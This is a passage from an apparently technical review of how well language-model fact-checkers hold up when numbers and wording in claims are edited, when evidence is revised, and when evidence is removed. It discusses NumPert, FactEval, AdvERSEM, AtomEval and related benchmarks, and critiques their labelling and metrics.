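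Only the label-preserving edits can expose a tendency to answer FALSE, which would go undetected on the originally false claims because FALSE is always the right answer for them. Nearly all the larger models got more than 90% of those claims right after every edit.

### Which edits the models missed

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with zero-shot prompts, which contain instructions but no examples. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before its verdict. The table omits two small models because Aarnes and Setty left them out of the main results.

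| Model | Unedited true claims | Numeration | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 69 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82 | 56 | 89 | 82 | 89 | 39 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, reasoning | 87 | 69 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84 | 59 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 43 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 86 | 78 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 34 | 12 |
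| GPT-4o | 80 | 73 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 57 | 68 | 75 | 79 | 25 | 11 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 33 | 20 |
| o3, reasoning | 76 | 85 | 89 | 91 | 89 | 25 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 55 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 72 | 83 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 59 | 17 |

No model was robust to every edit. The abstract gives drops of up to 62% for leading proprietary systems, but the paper also reports larger ones. GPT-4o mini dropped 74 points on masked numbers, and Llama 3.3 dropped 83 points when the prompt included two examples.

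Every model did worst on masked numbers and next worst on negative ones, but these edits are poor tests of whether a model can compare numbers. A claim that a stadium seats "######" people gives no figure, so the evidence cannot contradict it. NOT ENOUGH INFO would be the natural verdict, but the prompt allowed only true or false, and only false counted as correct. The models often treated the symbols as a blank to fill in from the evidence. In one case, Gemini accepted a masked claim about state spending on vehicles because the evidence gave a figure above $11 million.

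Some percentages can be negative, such as an inflation rate of -2.9%, which clearly differs from 2.9%. But many can't, and a reader who saw "-40% of voters" would suspect a typo. The models often treated the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen and ignored it. The scores are also imprecise because there were only 51 claims, so each claim changes a score by about 2 percentage points.

The other four edits produce claims a person might plausibly make. On these edits, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini rejected 83% to 97% of the false claims. Scores were lowest on numeration, where GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 got fewer than 60% right without reasoning.

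Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the numeration errors. The task only requires detecting that two numbers differ, and the same three models rejected 79% to 89% of the random replacements. In the label-preserving version, which changes only the notation, no model lost more than 3 points, so number words alone did not lead the models to reject true claims. However, a model that ignored number words would also pass that version, so the models may still be failing to read them.

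The small size of the change is probably part of the cause. In one example, the edited claim was that some states were getting more than $330,000 in federal money per COVID-19 case, while the figure in the evidence was $300,000. Gemini called the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". That verdict depends on how much error one tolerates, and some human readers would reach it too.

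With ranges, several models made the opposite mistake and rejected correct claims. Gemini without reasoning rejected 93% of wrong ranges, the best score, but accepted only 44% of correct ones, the worst score. GPT-4o rejected 91% and accepted 55%. Both models seem to have rejected many claims simply because they gave a range. Averaged over wrong and correct ranges, Gemini without reasoning came last of the 11 set-ups at 68.5%, and o3 came first at 84.3%. This counts against Aarnes and Setty's view that Gemini without reasoning offers the best balance by default, which they base partly on its lead in rejecting wrong ranges.

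Models had similar trouble with approximations. Gemini without reasoning accepted only 61% of correctly rounded claims. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes the same strictness in two models that checked claims generated from statistical tables. Llama 3.3 often called a claim false if it involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow for small differences. Even so, most of the claims that Qwen3 judged false were rejected for minor rounding. NumPert's zero-shot prompt gave no guidance about rounding, so how much was acceptable depended on the model.

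### Adding examples to the prompt

Aarnes and Setty also tried a two-shot prompt, which added one true and one false example with evidence. Llama 3.3 then accepted 92% of the unedited true claims, up from 87%, but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Its score fell from 69% to 46% on numeration and from 82% to 58% on ranges. It also accepted 86% of correct ranges, up from 70%, so the examples had made it more likely to answer TRUE. No score for GPT-5 or o3 changed by more than 4 points.

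The perturbation-aware prompt included a warning that the numbers might not match and one short example of each edit. In one example, Saturn has 789 moons in the claim and 274 in the evidence. All six examples are labeled false. Aarnes and Setty report results with this prompt for Qwen3 32B and Gemini, each with and without reasoning.

The improvement looks large on the label-flipping edits alone. Without reasoning, Qwen3 rose from 16% to 68% on masked numbers and from 43% to 76% on negative ones. With reasoning, Gemini rose from 59% to 88% on negative numbers. But the models could effectively see from the prompt how these cases would be scored, since one example gave a stadium's capacity as "######" and was labelled false.

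For plausible edits, the prompt mostly made the models answer FALSE more often. Gemini with reasoning accepted 63% of the unedited true claims, down from 72%, and Qwen3 without reasoning accepted 44% of correct ranges, down from 62%. Numeration, approximation and range each have two versions, so averaging a model's scores on both cancels out a general shift towards one answer. Of the 12 averages across the four set-ups, five were higher than with the zero-shot prompt and seven were lower, and the mean fell by about 1 point.

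### Longer evidence and longer reasoning

Aarnes and Setty counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in the zero-shot runs of two models with reasoning. Qwen3 wrote an average of 876 tokens of reasoning when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. Gemini averaged 877 and 635. Prompts were also longer in the cases the models got wrong, by only 3% for Gemini but by up to 65% for Qwen3 on approximations.

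In one extreme case, Qwen3 checked an edited claim that a politician's decision had caused about 34,000 veterans to lose their health insurance. The evidence supported at most 23,000. The model wrote nearly 7,000 tokens, repeating the evidence's number 198 times and the claim's number 135 times, and still reached the wrong verdict. With the perturbation-aware prompt, it rejected the claim in about 200 tokens.

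Aarnes and Setty conclude that long contexts and "overthinking" are associated with errors, but their comparisons do not show that length causes the errors. A difficult claim could produce both a long chain of reasoning and a wrong verdict. To isolate the effect of context length, a researcher would have to keep the claim and the decisive sentence fixed and vary only the amount of surrounding text. In the zero-shot table, Qwen3 did better with reasoning than without it on all four plausible edits, including by 19 points on numeration.

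One of the paper's examples of overthinking may be a labelling error. The claim is that more than 2 million work opportunities had been created and young people had taken more than 1 million of them. According to the evidence, the figures were 2.5 million and 1.1 million. Aarnes and Setty say the model should have rejected the claim, but the claim as printed agrees with the evidence. Lowering the number in a true "more than" claim leaves it true, as in the Academy Awards example in the FEVER guidelines.

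### Training on edited claims

In the 2026 follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty applied the same six edits to QuanTemp claims, but this time they also trained models on the edited claims. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main training method, QLoRA, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each selected weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 32. Half of the training examples were edited claims and half were originals.

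For comparison, they tested GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and untrained Qwen3 models with a zero-shot prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on true claims and on edits of those claims that flip the label. The last column combines the results for the four plausible edits, weighted by the number of claims.

| Model | Unedited | Numeration | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked | Four plausible edits |
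|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 39 | 17 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 54 | 20 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 86 | 70 | 85 | 82 | 87 | 27 | 9 | 81 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on unedited claims | 96 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on all six edits | 85 | 77 | 87 | 79 | 95 | 100 | >99 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on all six edits | 93 | 96 | 96 | 96 | >99 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

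These scores exclude answers that were not in the required format. On label-flipping edits, such answers made up 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers, 14% of Gemini's and 18% of the untrained 8B model's.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored within 6 points of GPT-5 in every column. It did no better than GPT-5 on masked numbers, as one would expect if the models' standard for choosing a verdict differs from the test's.

Aarnes and Setty emphasise that small trained models beat much larger ones. Across all six edits, the trained 8B model averaged 97.7% and the 0.6B model 88.4%, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. But training had taught the small models to call masked and negative numbers false, and GPT-5.4 Pro had received no such instruction. On the four plausible edits alone, the 8B model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro shrinks from about 24 points to 7, and the 0.6B model falls behind.

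Training on unedited claims only did the most harm. The 8B model then got 96% of unedited true claims right but no more than 13% of the edited ones. Aarnes and Setty explain that such a model has never seen a plausible claim with a number that contradicts the evidence, so it learns to confirm the claim's wording. The model may also have learned what evidence for a true claim tends to look like, since the unedited claims do not come in contrastive pairs. It would then still answer TRUE after the claim's number changed, because the evidence was the same.

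Accuracy also depended on which edits were in the training data. An 8B model trained without masked numbers got only 13% of them right, and one trained without numeration got 62% of numeration edits right. Leaving out approximations, ranges or random replacements made little difference to the label-flipping scores. Training on random replacements alone made the model tend to reject unfamiliar numbers even when they were correct. It rejected 98% of new random replacements but accepted only 18% of correct ranges.

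The model trained on all six edits avoided this problem. It accepted 89% to 93% of the true claims after label-preserving edits, compared with 77% to 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Correct and incorrect ranges have the same form, so the trained model must have used the values to tell them apart.

Aarnes and Setty offer another argument that the model compares quantities instead of recognising signs of editing. They grouped the test claims by how far the new number was from the old one. Training improved accuracy by 7.5 points for changes of up to 10%, but by only 2.9 points for changes of more than 100%. They argue that a model that only spotted conspicuous edits should improve more on the larger changes. However, the untrained model already got 96.7% of the largest changes right, so it had little room to improve. Training removed 88% of its errors on the largest changes and only 62% on the smallest,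 which weakens the argument.

The training carried over to Spanish claims, although it used only English data. Accuracy on label-flipping edits rose from 73.7% to 97.1%, but the 73.7% covers only the quarter of cases in which the untrained model gave a usable answer. On AVeriTeC, a set of real English claims, the trained and untrained models were about equally accurate where both gave a usable answer, but the untrained model gave no usable answer in 37.5% of cases.

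### When the number changes in the evidence

All of these edits change the claim, so they cannot rule out that models rely on memory. NumPert left changes to the evidence for later work. For the follow-up, Aarnes and Setty took such changes from VitaminC. They kept only items in which a real Wikipedia revision changed a number and the claim contained a quantity, and they dropped the NOT ENOUGH INFO cases. This left 11,887 test items, including 5,227 contrastive pairs in which a changed number in the evidence reverses the verdict.

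The table compares four versions of Qwen3 8B, with all figures in percentages. One error column gives the share of pairs in which the model accepted the claim despite refuting evidence, and the other gives the share in which it rejected the claim despite supporting evidence.

| Training data | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy on QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
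| None | 90.96 | 84.25 | 8.4 | 8.8 | – |
| QuanTemp, edited claims | 78.35 | 54.45 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 97.52 |
| VitaminC, revised evidence | 98.05 | 96.56 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 80.86 |
| Both | 98.25 | 97.15 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 98.20 |

The two members of each pair differ only in the supplied sentence, so the untrained model's pair accuracy of 84% is good evidence that it was using that sentence.

Training on edited claims lowered the model's item accuracy on this test by about 13 points and its pair accuracy by about 30. The error columns show that it rarely got both members of a pair wrong, so in about 45% of pairs it must have given both numbers the same verdict, usually TRUE.

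Aarnes and Setty found that when only the trained model got a pair wrong, it had often checked whether the two numbers were close, although the claim required one to be larger than the other. For example, it accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Checking for closeness works well enough on the edited QuanTemp claims, where correct rounding counts as true and false values are further away. It fails on VitaminC, where a revision can move a number just across the limit stated in the claim.

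A prompt that explained this mistake raised the trained model's pair accuracy from 54% to 69%, still well below the untrained model's. A prompt to extract the numbers and compare them step by step lowered the trained model's accuracy to 46%. The trained model returned only a verdict with every prompt, including this one, while the untrained model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each item. Part of the loss may therefore come from the missing reasoning, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of learning the wrong rule.

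The same training method also worked with examples from VitaminC, raising pair accuracy to 96.56%, but much of the gain over the untrained model came from following the answer format. On VitaminC, Aarnes and Setty counted unusable answers as errors, and the untrained model gave 704 of them, about two thirds of its errors. When the untrained model gave a usable verdict, it was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.05% for the VitaminC-trained model.

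Training on VitaminC did not carry over to edited claims either. The resulting model got 80.86% right on QuanTemp overall, but only 58% of the masked claims, which have no counterpart in VitaminC. A model trained on both training sets did slightly better on each test than the model trained for that test alone.

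## Reworded claims and faulty edits: FactEval and AtomEval

Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested this in *FACTEVAL* on 9,999 FEVER claims, a third for each label. They made 16 kinds of edit to the claims, ten to words and six to characters, treated every edit as preserving the label, and left the evidence unchanged.

FactEval tested three large language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) and a BERT model trained on FEVER. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, using zero-shot prompts for the large language models. Contractions and expansions count as one kind of edit. Rows marked "50%" give results for the heavier of two settings.

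| Edit | Example | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.4 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| Contraction | "did not" → "didn't" | 47.6 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Expansion | "didn't" → "did not" | 47.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| Number in words | "23" → "twenty-three" | 47.2 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Synonym for an adjective | "good" → "nice" | 46.8 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
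| Wrong verb form | "was" → "were" | 44.4 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Repeated word | "Curve" → "Curve Curve" | 43.2 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.2 |
| Repeated phrase | first quarter of the claim added at the end | 42.1 | 68.5 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| Tautology | "and true is true" added three times | 44.7 | 66.5 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Typo | "a innocent" → "ainnocent" | 44.2 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Jumbled word order | "did not act" → "not did act" | 35.7 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
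| Phonetic spelling, 50% | "was" → "wasss" | 39.6 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 64.0 |
| Repeated character | "contains" → "contaains" | 42.8 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Inserted character | "with" → "wtith" | 42.3 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Deleted character | "novel" → "novl" | 42.7 | 66.4 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| Swapped characters | "LinkedIn" → "Liknedin" | 39.1 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Look-alike characters, 50% | "Annie" → "Aññie" | 47.5 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
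| Digits for letters, 50% | "Mexican" → "M3xican" | 37.5 | 46.6 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

Mistral and Gemma lost less than 8 points on most edits. They lost 10 to 12 points on jumbled word order and look-alike characters, and about 26 when digits replaced letters. BERT started far ahead of the language models but lost 45 points when digits replaced letters, which put it below Gemma.

The character edits mainly test whether a model can read the claim. A person sees "Annie" in "Aññie", but the model receives different characters and may not connect the name with the evidence. In several of the printed examples, look-alike characters changed the model's verdict from a correct SUPPORTS or REFUTES to NOT ENOUGH INFO, which fits this explanation.

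Other prompts did not solve the problem. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on unedited claims rose to 83.8%, but it still fell to 43.0% when digits replaced letters. When asked to reason step by step, Mistral scored 81.1% before the edit and 42.7% after it. The labelled examples lowered Gemma's accuracy on unedited claims to 61.3%.

Mamta and Cocarascu rank the models by "attack success rate", which usually equals the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. They call Gemma the most robust model when the prompt includes examples, but some of its figures are inconsistent. Contractions lowered its accuracy from 61.25% to 49.54%, a relative fall of 19%, but the reported success rate is 7.11%.

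### Losses with a shared cause

On each of the first four edits in the table, BERT lost between 12 and 13 points, Llama lost about 10, and Mistral and Gemma lost 2 to 3. These edits affect different words, and many short claims have no contraction, number or adjective to change. Each model's similar losses across the four edits therefore suggest a shared cause, such as a formatting change that the editing scripts made to every claim. One printed example does have extra spaces around its punctuation.

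If there is a shared cause, it accounts for about two thirds of BERT's loss on typos and three quarters of Llama's. Running unedited claims through the same scripts would have shown how much the scripts alone reduced accuracy.

Some edits also changed what the claim said. Swapping characters turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma then changed their verdicts from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, which counted as an error even though it is correct if the evidence gives 1997. The synonym edit turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into *A Nice Day to Die Hard*. Jumbling the words of "Brazil beat Italy" could reverse the result of the match. NumPert's masked and negative numbers raised a similar doubt about whether the assigned label was still right.

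### Editing a graph of the claim's meaning

*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) edits the meaning of claims more systematically. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of concepts connected by labelled roles. In the graph for "Patrick Makau finished the marathon in 2 hours", the central concept is finishing, which is linked to Makau as the one who finishes and to the run that he finishes. The run is also linked to Makau, the marathon and the duration.

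GPT-4o converted each claim into a graph, edited the graph and turned it back into a sentence. Some edits were meant to preserve the claim's label, such as adding "according to industry insiders" to the claim that Hammer Film Productions had abandoned *The Woman in Black* to work on another film. Other edits were meant to flip the label, such as putting "The general public doubts that" in front of a claim about the screenwriter Andrew Kevin Walker.

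Both examples have questionable labels. Evidence about Walker's birth and career does not cover what the public doubts, and evidence about a film studio may not cover insiders. NOT ENOUGH INFO would be a reasonable verdict in both cases, but the test allowed only SUPPORTS and REFUTES.

GPT-4o also checked its own edits by comparing each new claim with the original. For a label-flipping edit, it had to confirm that the two claims contradicted each other. This check is sound only if the original claim is true, since two false claims can contradict each other. For a label-preserving edit, it had to confirm only that the claims did not contradict each other, so a new claim could pass even if it added something the evidence did not support.

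People who labelled a sample of the edited claims agreed with the assigned label for 23 of 24 label-preserving edits but only 13 of 33 label-flipping ones. Dhole and colleagues therefore also built a test of 200 claims, made from 20 originals, and corrected the edits by hand. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on FEVER 2.0 claims, averaged over six kinds of label-preserving edit and five kinds of label-flipping edit.

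| Claims | Label-preserving | Label-flipping | All 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic edits | 70 | 36 | 54.5 |
| Edits corrected by hand | 89 | 59 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o scored 83.3% on unedited claims, 29 points higher than on the automatic edits and 8 points higher than on the corrected ones. The loss was therefore nearly three quarters smaller on the corrected edits. This comparison is rough because the corrected edits came from only 20 claims, which may have been easier than the 78 in the unedited test.

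The label errors alone could explain the 36%. Suppose a share *v* of the assigned labels is right, there are only two labels, and a verifier's true accuracy is *a* on all the items. It scores a point when both the label and the verdict are right, or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

*va* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)

With *v* = 13/33, a perfect verifier would score 39%, lower than the 50% that random guessing would score. The estimate of *v* is imprecise because it comes from only 33 claims, but GPT-4o's score of 36% is not evidence that it misread the claims.

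Label errors explain much less of the 70% on automatic label-preserving edits, because people agreed with nearly all of those labels. GPT-4o still had trouble with label-flipping edits after the hand corrections. It got only half of the hedges that flip the label right, compared with 90% of those meant to preserve it. Adding graph edits to the training data raised GPT-4o mini's average on the corrected test from 78.4% to 85.0%.

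### Claims with one false part

An edit can also be too easy to detect. In many tests, the edited number or name is the most prominent part of the claim, so a verifier that checks only that part will pass. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built claims in which the most prominent part is true and another part is false.

They started from true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini built a graph with three layers: five facts stated directly in the evidence, three statements that combine those facts, and three conclusions based on those statements. The model then changed one of the combined statements or conclusions, kept the five facts the same, and wrote a claim based on the changed version.

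One trial accepted only Japanese women with a certain kind of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The edited claim gives the right disease and tumour size but falsely adds that women can enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. Liu and colleagues wanted claims that a reader could refute only by combining several pieces of evidence, but the eligibility rule about Japanese women is enough to refute this one.

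One of the researchers checked all 685 generated claims and dropped 102, mostly because they were ambiguous. The table shows how often each model accepted true claims, ordinary false claims from the original datasets, and the new false claims, as percentages averaged over the three types of evidence.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims accepted | New false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
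| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 7 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 83 | 11 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83 | 12 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66 | 25 | 36 |

Every model accepted more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones on all three types of evidence. The average acceptance rate across models rose from 10% to 19% for trials, from 10% to 19% for tables and from 14% to 27% for charts. The gap remained in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about trials but only 73.4% of the new ones.

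Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most salient part of a claim, which they define as the part the evidence addresses most directly, and accept the claim if the evidence supports that part. A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part. Both procedures give the same verdict when an edit changes the salient part, so testing a model on ordinary false claims cannot show which procedure it uses.

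Length does not seem to explain the result, since accuracy hardly changed when the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per dataset in a longer, more formal style. The models also did not simply lack the relevant facts. Giving them the five facts from the graph did not consistently help, but adding the statements that combined those facts did.

That second result also suggests another explanation, that a model may try to check every part of a claim but fail at the parts that require combining facts. The researchers also had a language model score written reasoning for how thoroughly it checked each part, and the reasoning behind wrong acceptances scored much lower than the reasoning behind correct rejections. But one of the four scoring criteria penalizes reasoning that notes a gap in the evidence and accepts the claim anyway, so a wrong verdict can itself lower the score.

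The models also differ in how readily they accept claims, whether true or false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer of the new false claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but also fewer true ones. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to split a claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported each part, Gemini behaved more like Claude, rejecting more false claims and more true ones.

A few wrong labels would matter most for the best models. GPT-5.4 accepted only 4 percentage points more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. If 4% of the new claims were true or too ambiguous to reject, they could account for the whole difference. The person who checked the claims could see which part GPT-5-mini had made false, so the claims may have looked more clearly false to that person than to a reader who saw only the evidence.

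### Does the original proposition survive?

In tests that use a language model to rewrite claims, researchers usually count a rewrite as successful if the verifier changes its verdict. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) also requires the rewrite to still assert the original proposition. Its tests use 400 FEVER claims labelled REFUTES that the verifier had judged correctly before the rewrite. If a rewrite corrects the false detail, SUPPORTS becomes the right verdict, and a verifier that changes its verdict to SUPPORTS has made no error.

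AtomEval splits each claim into simple facts with a subject, a relation, an object and an optional modifier. In the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, the film is the subject, "is" the relation, "American film" the object and "made in 2010" the modifier. The evidence dates the film to 2007. A rewrite by Mistral-7B changes only the modifier, giving the year as 2007, but it is invalid because it no longer states the false proposition under test. A rewrite by GPT-4.1 is valid because it keeps 2010 and changes only the presentation.

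The software compares each fact in the rewrite with the most similar fact in the original. If exactly three of the four components match, the rewrite fails and its score is 0. Otherwise the score is

*S* = max(0, 1 − 0.3*D* − 0.3*K* − 0.3*T* − 0.1*L*)

*D* is the share of the original facts that the rewrite loses. *K* is the number of contradictory pairs of facts in the rewrite, divided by its number of facts. *T* is the share of the rewrite's facts found in neither the original claim nor the evidence, and *L* is the share found in the evidence but not in the original claim. If a rewrite keeps the original claim's only fact and adds one found in neither source, then *T* = 1/2 and the other three terms are 0, so the score is 0.85.

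The first rule fails to catch rewrites that change two components. Suppose the rewrite is "*Reign Over Me* is a drama film made in 2007", and the software treats "drama film" as different from "American film". The only original fact is gone, so *D* = 1, and the new fact comes from the evidence, so *L* = 1. The score is still 0.6, although the claim is now true.

The verifier was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on FEVER. The table shows how often rewrites changed its verdict, averaged over five rewriting strategies. The last column gives the share of the verdict-changing rewrites that AtomEval rejects, calculated from the two averages.

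| Model that wrote the rewrites | Raw success rate | Valid success rate | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 20.6% | 42% |
| All three | 25.3% | 16.6% | 34% |

The gap varies widely between strategies. With one strategy, Mistral's success rate fell from 51.84% to 24.00%, so more than half of the apparent successes were invalid. With another, Qwen's rate fell only from 55.50% to 52.00%. The second strategy leaves information out, and the test uses false claims. If the missing detail was what made a claim false, the shorter claim may be true, so 52% could still be too high.

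Part of the gap may come from how Cen calculated the rates. GPT-4's raw rates correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 380, and its valid rates to whole numbers out of 400. By count, 103 of GPT-4's 125 successes were valid, so 18% were lost, compared with 22% when calculated from the rates.

Faulty rewrites also do not explain why GPT-4 succeeded so rarely. Its valid success rate was still only about a quarter of Mistral's.

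Human annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites (52%) invalid. This is higher than the 34% in the table, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the annotators also judged rewrites that had failed to change the verdict. AtomEval also makes errors. It flagged 83% of the rewrites in which annotators saw a distorted core fact, and 77% of its flags for such distortions were correct. For contradictions within a rewrite, the figures were 61% and 67%.

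### How the choice of judge changes the result

Researchers often ask a language model whether an edit has flipped the label, because human annotation is slow and expensive. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the answer depends on which model is the judge. Five models edited texts from three datasets using two methods, and 15 models judged whether the labels had changed. In a separate study, 90 people judged samples of 45 edited texts for each combination of model, dataset and method.

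The dataset closest to fact-checking was SNLI, whose sentence pairs resemble claims and evidence. People judged that every sampled SNLI edit had flipped the label. For edits written by Llama3-8B with one of the methods, the models' estimates of the share that had flipped ranged from about 38% to 72%. A researcher could therefore report that most of these edits had worked or that most had failed, depending only on which model judged them.

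Nearly all the judges reported more flipped labels than people did on film reviews, where the edits were meant to reverse the sentiment, but they mostly reported fewer on news topics. A researcher therefore cannot correct for a judge by adding a fixed amount. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average.

The judges that agreed with people most often came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. Models trained on the dataset were usually the most accurate at classifying its original texts, but they were poor judges of edited ones. A high score on ordinary FEVER claims therefore would not show that a model can label edited claims reliably. Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap between the training data and the test may bias the trained models.

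The human results are also an imperfect standard, because agreement between annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covers only open models that were current in early 2025 or before, so newer judges may do better.

AdvERSEM used GPT-4o to write the edits, to check them and to serve as one of the verifiers under test. If GPT-4o processes a kind of negation incorrectly, it can write a faulty edit, pass it as valid and then give the expected verdict for the wrong reason. In their test of surface cues, Ravuru and Srivastava avoided part of this problem by having a different model check GPT-4o's edits.

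A correctly labelled test can still differ from real fact-checking. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built DRUID, a dataset of real claims with passages retrieved from the web. Annotators labelled each passage by its stance on the claim. Compared with DRUID, two synthetic datasets exaggerated features that are rare in retrieved text, which inflated measurements of how much the supplied text influenced the models' answers. Synthetic evidence can therefore make a model look more responsive to evidence than it is in practice, whereas wrong labels usually make a good verifier look worse.

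### How much fragility comes from faulty edits

The percentage varies across these tests. AtomEval's results suggest that about a third of the reported successes on claims rewritten by language models are faulty, ranging from 6% to 54% across strategies and models. Faulty edits could account for nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's loss on AdvERSEM's automatic edits, and the label-flipping scores are too unreliable to interpret. In FactEval, a shared cause may account for most of BERT's and Llama's losses on the mildest edits, but it can't explain losses of 26 points or more when digits replace letters.

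A sound test therefore needs people to relabel the edited claims from the evidence, without knowing the intended label. They need NOT ENOUGH INFO as an option, because many faulty edits produce a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. If the test is too large to label in full, they can label a random sample of each kind of edit. An average over all kinds would have hidden the difference between 23 of 24 and 13 of 33 in AdvERSEM.

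A language model can help filter the edits if it comes from a different family than both the model that wrote them and the verifier under test. It should compare the new claim with the evidence, because comparing it only with the original claim is not enough to determine its label. The researchers then need to check the filter against the human labels and report how many edits it removed.

The unedited claims should go through the same scripts as the edited ones, and both scores should come from the same source claims. Otherwise a change in formatting or an easier sample can look like an effect of the edit. Scores should include only edits with confirmed labels and be reported separately for label-preserving and label-flipping edits.

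## Evidence removed: does the verdict survive without its grounds?

The last of the five edits to the Marlen Bridge example removed the decisive sentence from the evidence, which should change the verdict to NOT ENOUGH INFO. This kind of edit is known as evidence ablation. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* to test whether a verifier's verdict depends on the sentences it cites, a test they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation.

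### Four rounds of deletion

The verifier receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again about the same claim. They then delete any newly cited sentences and continue in this way, for four rounds of deletions in total.

In one example, sentence 1 of the evidence supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted that sentence, a small Llama model still answered SUPPORTS and cited sentence 7, which does not support the claim. In other cases, models kept the verdict and cited nothing.

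Deng and colleagues used only claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Let *a*<sub>0</sub> be the share of claims that the verifier labels correctly with the full text, and *a*<sub>*r*</sub> the share that still get the original label after *r* deletions. A low *a*<sub>*r*</sub> is therefore good. Dividing by the starting accuracy gives *g*<sub>*r*</sub> = *a*<sub>*r*</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>, and three scores follow:

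- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − *g*<sub>1</sub>
- End-State Retention = 1 − *g*<sub>4</sub>
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>)/4

High values are good on all three scores. Despite its name, End-State Retention is the proportion of the starting accuracy lost by the last round.

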